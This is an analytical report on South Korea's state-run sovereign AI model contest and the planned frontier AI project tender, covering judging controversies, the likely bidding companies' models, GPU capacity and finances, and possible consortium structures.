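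The contest has had trouble with its choice of judges. Of the eight people who judged the supplementary call that brought in Motif, five had taken part in earlier evaluations, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. Three of the five had served in the first stage, when Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which organises such panels, has 7,521 registered judges, but 57% of them had judged nothing in five years, and the busiest 320 handled 38% of the work. Park Yun-kyu, the agency's head, promised parliament that he would look at the problem again.

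A returning judge isn't necessarily biased, and experience helps with a subject this technical, but a judge who has already found a company's technology inadequate may be slow to change that opinion. Finding independent judges for the frontier AI project will be harder still, because large consortia could include many of the companies and universities that employ the country's AI experts. The ministry could invite judges from abroad, as long as bidders accept that foreigners will read their plans.

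The choice of each judge matters more on a small panel. In August, ten experts controlled 35 marks. Five came from universities, three from industry and two from research institutes. If the ministry takes a simple average, one judge who marks a bidder ten points lower than the others do will reduce its total by one point, which is more than the gap between SK Telecom's and Upstage's scores. Lee Seung-hyun, who otherwise defended the evaluation, thought ten people's written opinions were too little to base 35 marks on. A larger panel would help, and so would written reasons that another judge could check.

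The ministry was also slow to publish the marks. On 18 August it named only the three survivors, because Ryu feared that people would misread the details or that publishing them would harm a company. Two days later it published the top mark in each part and named the team that earned it. It released the full results on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. By then Motif, which had at first accepted its elimination, had filed an objection but ruled out returning for the third stage (유, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*).

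Objections were of limited use in the contest. Kim Kyung-man said the ministry would focus on whether the procedure had been unfair and would decide within 15 days. ZDNet Korea reported that the ministry had dismissed Motif's objection by 11 September, with detailed reasons to follow. A losing bidder for the frontier AI project would have far more at stake, and the ministry would have to settle any objections before signing the investment agreement. If it chose the developer on 26 February and allowed the same 15 days, it could not sign until mid-March.

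## The likely bidders and their strengths

Neither the science ministry nor the main press accounts of its plans have named a bidder for the frontier AI project. On 2 October Ryu Je-myung said the ministry had not decided which company would be the anchor or how others would join it, according to 안. None of the company heads and academics whose reactions 김 collected on 3 December said their organisation would bid. On 12 November Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, described the company's growing AI infrastructure business to investors, but the account of the call by 정 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] 네이버 "2조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯물류 자회사 설립, 배송 경쟁력 강화"* does not mention the project.

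Unless individual firms have said more elsewhere, the likely bidders have to be inferred from which companies have built large models, which have won state AI contracts and which could raise trillions of won.

Such inferences can easily be wrong. On 9 August, *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열* (박, 2026) named six companies that were recruiting partners to lead bids for "AI for All", the free chatbot programme. Only four of them applied. On the afternoon of the deadline, 18 August, *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참* (서, 2026) reported that Naver Cloud would not bid, but still expected a bid from LG Uplus, the LG group's mobile operator. That evening, *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은* (남, 2026) listed the six applicants, who included two firms that 박 had not named but not LG Uplus.

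The deadline was a week later than the ministry had announced in July, so bidders had four weeks to find partners. The judges took only ten days to choose.

### The three teams still in the contest

LG set up LG AI Research in December 2020, and the laboratory has released EXAONE models since 2021. Its co-president, Lee Hong-lak, is also a professor at the University of Michigan. The laboratory's contest model got the best marks from the expert panel in August but the lowest score of the four teams on the Artificial Analysis index. Two other LG companies could help with infrastructure. LG CNS builds and runs data centres, and LG Uplus is building a large one in Paju, north of Seoul.

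LG would have more trouble funding the project than its size suggests. The group does not make memory chips, so it has not benefited from the boom that filled the Future Response Fund. LG Electronics, its best-known company, made an operating profit of about 2.5 trillion won in 2025. If the private contribution equalled the state's, it would take nearly two years of that profit. Several LG companies would probably have to share the cost.

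LG AI Research began as a unit of the LG Management Development Institute, which the group's holding company owns. Unless LG has since made it a separate company, the state cannot buy shares in it. LG would first have to create a company, transfer the researchers and decide which EXAONE technology goes with them.

An LG bid would also raise a conflict-of-interest question, because the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, headed LG AI Research until joining the cabinet in July 2025. That does not show favouritism, and the ministry has eliminated other teams on published grounds. But rivals would want to know whether Bae took part in the decision, and the ministry could address this in advance by keeping the minister out of it. Naver has a similar connection to the government, because Ha Jung-woo, who led AI research at Naver Cloud, became the president's senior secretary for AI in June 2025.

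SK Telecom narrowly had the highest total in August. Its first contest model, A.X K1, had 519 billion parameters and was then the largest Korean model. Its successor is A.X K2. In August 2025 the company opened a cluster of more than 1,000 B200s, so it has run equipment on the scale of the contest but not of the frontier AI project. For "AI for All", it presented itself as a "full-stack" company that could supply everything from data centres to the finished service.

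SK Telecom's operating profit fell to about 1.1 trillion won in 2025, after hackers stole data on more than 20 million customers. Its strength is the rest of the SK group. SK hynix, which makes memory for AI chips, earned an operating profit of about 47 trillion won that year, ten times the state's planned investment. South Korea's holding-company rules limit how SK hynix can own part of another SK company, and its shareholders would want a reason to pay for a language model. But no other team has a sister company that could so easily provide the whole private contribution.

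SK Telecom could also cover part of its contribution with any Anthropic shares it still holds. It invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, when the company was worth about $5 billion, and Anthropic's value had risen more than thirtyfold by September 2025.

Upstage has less capital, but research is a larger part of its business. Kim Sung-hoon, who had led AI development at Naver, founded the company with colleagues in 2020. Its models are called Solar, and in August its model scored higher on the index than those of SK Telecom and LG AI Research. Amazon and the American chipmaker AMD are among its investors, and the state-backed National Growth Fund has also decided to invest. Upstage's funding is still small compared with the project's 4.7 trillion won, so it could hardly lead a bid without much richer partners.

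In January 2026 Kakao reached a preliminary agreement to transfer the operator of the web portal Daum to Upstage in exchange for Upstage shares. Upstage and Daum then joined KT's consortium for "AI for All", as 서 reported. Upstage therefore has working relationships with Kakao and KT, two large companies outside the contest, although neither has committed money to a frontier bid.

### Naver Cloud and the other eliminated teams

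Naver Cloud probably has the strongest case among the firms outside the contest's third stage. It is the cloud and AI subsidiary of Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, and it released its first very large Korean language model in 2021. In January 2026 Naver said it had completed a cluster of 4,000 B200 GPUs, which it described as the largest in the country. The plan for the frontier AI project calls for more than twice as many GPUs, of a newer type, but Naver's cluster is much closer to that scale than the contest's allotment of about 1,000 GPUs per team.

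In September 2026 Naver Cloud also won a state contract to build a model specialised in cybersecurity. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that the company beat a consortium led by SK Telecom. The ministry gave Naver Cloud high marks for its technology, development strategy and partnership with industry and universities. Its consortium has 32 members, including LG CNS, LG Uplus and several major universities.

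The award shows that the ministry is willing to trust Naver Cloud with a national model eight months after eliminating it from the contest. Two LG companies joined a rival of LG AI Research, which shows that large groups do not always act as blocs. The award is limited evidence of readiness for the frontier AI project, because the state will provide at most 256 B200 GPUs over ten months. The work will also continue into the summer of 2027, when a winning bidder would need its best engineers on the larger model.

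Naver has more experience raising money for infrastructure than most bidders. At an AI summit in San Francisco in July, it secured a $10 billion investment base for "AI factories", which are large data centres for AI work (유, 2026, *9500억달러 AI 협력 성사···삼성·SK·현대차·네이버, 글로벌 빅테크와 맞손(종합)*). It is building them with Nvidia and Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. But that money is for renting out computing power, and some of it comes from abroad. Naver could not count it as matching funds unless its partners agreed and the rules allowed foreign investment.

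Naver could lose revenue by using the same infrastructure for the frontier AI project. Choi Soo-yeon told investors that the business would start with 55 megawatts in 2027 and reach 200 megawatts in 2028. An American AI company has already signed a contract worth about 2 trillion won for roughly 20 megawatts, and Naver is negotiating with more than ten other customers. The project would need up to about 35 megawatts, almost exactly the remaining 2027 capacity. At the first contract's price, Naver could sell that capacity for about 3.5 trillion won. Without a guaranteed payment for its space, Naver might earn more by staying out of the tender.

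Naver's operating profit fell by 20.9% to 451 billion won in the third quarter, despite record revenue. At that rate, the project's 4.7 trillion won equals more than two and a half years of profit. Naver also expects to spend nearly 1 trillion won on logistics by 2030. *네카오 3Q 수익, AI 투자 규모차로 희비…‘실행형’ 에이전트에 베팅* (박, 2026) attributed the gap in profitability between Naver and Kakao to how much each was investing in AI, and a frontier bid would widen that gap.

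Motif Technologies has the best recent test result of any likely bidder, scoring 47 on the index in August. Its parent company, Moreh, makes software for running large groups of AI chips. When the ministry eliminated Motif, Ryu called its technology world-class and noted that it had achieved this with a small research staff, as 안 reported. He offered no special support but said Motif could apply to other state programmes. A small team can build a very good model, but the lead developer also needs people to keep 10,000 GPUs running, prepare data, test for safety and serve customers, so Motif looks more valuable as a partner than as a lead.

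NC AI is harder to rank. The games company NCSoft created it as a subsidiary in February 2025. It built a model of more than 100 billion parameters for the contest's first stage but came last, and its parent made an operating loss in 2024. It would be most useful to a bid that needed its knowledge of games, 3D images and virtual worlds. In January 2026, NC AI and Naver Cloud both declined to re-enter the contest through the supplementary call that Motif won, so the ministry cannot assume that eliminated firms will want another chance.

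### Kakao, KT and possible investors

KT and Kakao were both eliminated at the contest's presentation stage, before the main rounds, but both won places in "AI for All" in August. According to 서, the 2027 budget for that programme is enough to serve about 10 million users a day. A bidder with a place in the programme would have an obvious outlet for a new model and plenty of user feedback.

Kakao runs KakaoTalk, the messaging service that almost everyone in South Korea uses. It also has some experience buying GPUs in large numbers. In 2025 the state paid three companies to buy and run about 13,000 GPUs, and Kakao's share was about 2,400 B200s. NHN Cloud, a smaller cloud company, took more than 7,600 GPUs, so it could be a useful partner in a frontier bid even though it is not known for large language models.

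Kakao's alliances suggest that it is unlikely to bid. *네이버는 엔비디아·AMD, 카카오는 구글·오픈AI...두 기업의 같은 길, 다른 동맹* (박, 2026) contrasts Naver, which builds data centres with chipmakers, with Kakao, which works with OpenAI and Google on services for KakaoTalk. Kakao develops its own Kanana models, but it can offer its users the world's leading models without paying to train one. Leading development of a Korean rival to its partners' products would be a change of strategy.

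KT has a similar conflict. In 2024 it agreed to a five-year AI and cloud partnership with Microsoft worth about 2.4 trillion won, though it has also built its own model, Mi:dm. For "AI for All" it emphasised its alliance of Korean AI companies, which includes Upstage and Motif. That consortium is the closest to a ready-made frontier bid from outside the large technology groups, because it combines two of the contest's higher-scoring developers with a national telecommunications company. But the partners joined to run a chatbot using existing models, which requires far less money and trust than owning a company together.

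The richest groups may prefer to invest rather than lead. 유's report on the San Francisco summit described plans by Samsung and SK to expand chip supply and infrastructure, and by Hyundai to develop AI for robots, vehicles and factories. All three would gain from a strong Korean model, since Samsung and SK sell memory to AI companies and Hyundai could use the model in its products. None of those plans commits money to the frontier AI project.

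### The field compared

The index scores in the table are from August 2026, when Artificial Analysis tested only the four teams then in the contest. Naver Cloud, NC AI, Kakao and KT have no score from that test, but this is not evidence of how good their models are now.

| Firm | Model and August index score | Large GPU clusters | Matching money | Research staff | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
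| LG AI Research | EXAONE: 31 | About 1,000 GPUs in the contest | Several LG companies would have to share the cost | Permanent laboratory since 2020 | LG CNS, LG Uplus |
| SK Telecom | A.X: 35 | Own cluster of over 1,000 B200s | Limited alone, very strong if SK hynix joins | In-house team with university partners | SK group, Seoul National University, KAIST |
| Upstage | Solar: 37 | About 1,000 GPUs in the contest | Needs outside investors | Research-led start-up | KT, Kakao, AMD, Amazon |
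| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X: not tested | Cluster of 4,000 B200s | Good access to investors, but falling profit | Has built very large models since 2021 | Nvidia, AMD, Brookfield, 31 cybersecurity partners |
| Motif Technologies | Motif: 47 | GPUs in the contest until August | Needs outside investors | Small, with strong results | Moreh, KT |
| NC AI | VAETKI: not tested | GPUs in the contest until January | Depends on NCSoft | Specialists in games and 3D content | NCSoft |
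| Kakao | Kanana: not tested | About 2,400 B200s under a state programme | Would compete with spending on its services | In-house team | OpenAI, Google |
| KT | Mi:dm: not tested | Data-centre operator | Large company with other network costs | In-house team, plus its partners' | Upstage, Motif, Microsoft |

The companies that scored best in the August test have the least money, while those with the most money or computing power scored lower or did not take it. This gives bidders a reason to combine even if the ministry does not require it.

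### A large group with a start-up

The simplest combination pairs a large group that supplies capital and data-centre space with a start-up that supplies researchers. In theory, SK hynix, which has large profits, and Motif, which has researchers, could each provide what the other lacks, and so could a rich industrial investor and Upstage, which also has researchers.

The partners would have to agree on who controls the technical work. A group that pays for nearly all the private shares will expect to appoint the managers, but the start-up's researchers may leave if less experienced people choose the model's design. Giving the start-up the right to appoint the technical head for the first two years would reassure them, and the group might accept this if it could replace the head after a missed milestone, such as a failed test run.

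Staffing is also difficult. If the start-up lends most of its researchers to the project, it has few people left to serve its own customers. If the researchers move permanently, the start-up may have little business left, and its earlier investors will want payment for the loss. South Korean law generally requires each employee's consent to a transfer, so a bid that promises 50 named researchers needs consent from all of them.

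The partners also need to separate the start-up's existing models from the new one. A start-up could license its code and training methods to the project while keeping the right to sell its current models. But once the same people work on both, they will use improvements from each in the other. The partners should agree in the contract who owns a technique that researchers invent for the frontier model and then use in a smaller product for a hospital.

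"AI for All" used a quota to encourage cooperation. 서 reported that at least half of the models in each service had to be Korean models that met the contest's originality standard, at least 30% had to come from another Korean developer, and no more than 20% could be foreign. A quota like this works for a chatbot that sends questions to several models, but not for training a single model, because 30% of a network's parameters cannot sensibly come from another company. For the frontier AI project, the ministry would have to judge whether each partner's role is real.

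### A joint company of former rivals

A joint company could bring together more of the country's experienced researchers than any single firm employs. In late September, 헤럴드경제 미주판 reported that the ministry was considering either a special purpose company combining several firms or a project led by one of them. Under one option, the state would own 30% of the new company and private investors would have to find about 11 trillion won, which a single firm would struggle to provide.

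The state has already tried a joint company for AI. In 2025 the ministry invited bids to build and run the National AI Computing Centre through a special purpose company in which public bodies would own 51%. Nobody bid in the first two rounds. Companies disliked the state's control and a clause that could have forced them to buy back the public shares. The ministry then cut the public stake to below 30% and dropped the clause. A single consortium then applied, led by Samsung SDS and including Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT.

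That precedent shows that rivals will invest together if the terms suit them, and that a tender can attract no bids even when many companies are capable of bidding. But a data centre is easier to share than a model. Each owner can use its part of the building without seeing the others' work, whereas researchers training one model have to agree on its design, its data and what to do when a run goes wrong.

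Former contest rivals have the advantage of already knowing much of each other's work, because the teams publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Each team still keeps its training data, software and record of failed experiments private. That record may be a firm's most valuable contribution, because it could save the new company from repeating expensive mistakes. It is also very hard to price, and a partner that leaves cannot take the knowledge back.

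The founders would have to choose a starting point. If they built on SK Telecom's methods, LG's researchers would need to learn a new system, and SK Telecom could ask for more shares. Starting afresh would be fairer but slower. A team could settle this by comparing designs in several small training runs under identical conditions, though even a few weeks' delay would be hard to fit into the ministry's timetable.

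A competition review could take more time. Large companies generally have to notify the Korea Fair Trade Commission before they complete a joint venture. A normal review takes up to 30 days, and the commission can extend it by 90. A company that combined most of the leading Korean model developers would deserve careful review because it might leave customers with fewer Korean alternatives. Even a 30-day review would take up most of the time between a late February selection and the end of March.

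### Where universities fit

Universities can't provide the matching money, but they could do work that companies tend to neglect. They could design tests the developer has not seen, study why the model fails, and try risky methods on small models before the company uses them at full size. Naver Cloud's cybersecurity consortium and several contest teams include universities.

Academic work does not fit easily into a company that sells shares, because students need to publish their results to finish a doctorate and investors may want to keep them secret. The partners could let the university publish after a fixed delay, perhaps six months, unless the work reveals a security weakness. They would also need to settle who owns inventions by students the company does not employ.

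The project could also leave universities short of researchers. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at KAIST, the country's leading science university, and head of a national AI research hub, feared after the budget vote that funding for basic research might remain too low. He said he had asked the government to support young researchers and students as well as trying to catch up. If the lead developer hires the best doctoral students before they finish, it will fill its own positions but make the next shortage worse. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University suggested bringing back retired AI specialists as mentors, which could help with teaching, though few of them will have trained models on thousands of modern GPUs.

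### The finalists' choice

The two teams that survive in February can join the frontier project or keep developing their models for industry. Ryu said the ministry was studying how large an incentive would be appropriate for either option.

The industry track is cheaper and safer. Choi Dong-won estimated in August that GPU time would be worth 40 billion won per team for six months, so a finalist would receive about 80 billion won's worth over a year at the same rate. It would not have to sell shares or find matching money, and it could keep all its researchers. A model for factories or banks also has more obvious customers than a general model that must compete with free Chinese ones.

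Its weakness is that the finalist would fall further behind the frontier. Specialised products usually start from a general model, so improving the general model improves many of them. If the lead developer succeeds and lets other companies adapt its work, the finalist's own general model may lose much of its value. The finalist could then build products on the frontier model, but it would depend on a rival for its most important component.

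SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage would weigh the tender differently. LG's factories, chemical plants and electronics businesses give LG AI Research plenty of industrial work inside its own group. SK Telecom already has a place in "AI for All" and a sister company with money, so the frontier project would extend its current work. Upstage sells software that reads and processes business documents, which fits the industry track well. It would benefit the most from GPUs it could never afford alone, but it could also lose the most control.

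A finalist could lend some researchers to a frontier consortium and keep the rest on its own model. The ministry would have to check that the same people were not working full time on two state projects. The finalist's partners would also want to know which project would take priority if an important researcher left. Nam quoted an industry official who argued that, because companies had already committed large resources to the contest, any frontier project should be linked to it. One practical way to link them would be to let a finalist license its contest model to the lead developer for a published price, whether or not the finalist joined the winning bid.

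If bids close before the contest ends, all three teams must decide whether to bid for the frontier project before they know if the other track is open to them. The team that comes third has no promised support in 2027, so bidding is insurance for whichever team thinks it is most likely to lose.

### Bidding after elimination

An eliminated firm that wins the tender could make up for a public failure with a much larger success and gain computing power that would otherwise take years to pay for. Naver Cloud's cybersecurity award has probably lowered the risk of bidding, because customers can see that elimination did not end its work on state models.

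A second defeat would still damage Naver Cloud, because customers may dismiss one loss as a dispute over rules but see another as a sign that its technology is weak. It could limit that risk by joining a consortium as the provider of computing power, which would also avoid some of the argument over its use of a foreign component. But a supporting role might earn Naver little more than it already makes from renting out GPUs, and a competitor would gain the experience of training the model.

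The balance is different for Motif, which has fewer customers to lose and a test score that other bidders want. Its bargaining position is strongest before the third-stage results, since a surviving team may publish a better model in January or February. If Motif joins a larger partner, it should settle its shares and its role before then, though the partner would prefer to wait.

### Evidence that would favour each type of bid

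A contract for a finished data centre and a board resolution that commits cash would make a single large company's bid look much stronger than a statement of support from the group's chairman would. SK Telecom's bid would gain most from a commitment by SK hynix, and LG AI Research's from a new company that could sell shares to the state. Naver Cloud would need to show that it had set aside capacity its other customers could not claim.

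A start-up's bid depends more on independent tests. The small size of Upstage or Motif would matter less if the company kept a clear lead on unseen questions and had signed commitments from investors that take effect if it wins. The judges should also look for a successful training run on several thousand GPUs, perhaps rented, since good results from 1,000 do not prove that a team can manage ten times as many.

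A joint company's best evidence would be a signed shareholders' agreement that names the technical head, the researchers who will transfer and the owner of each existing technology. If the founders announced the partnership but left those matters until after selection, the ministry would be choosing companies that had not yet agreed on how to work as one company. A group of weaker partners with a finished agreement might start sooner.
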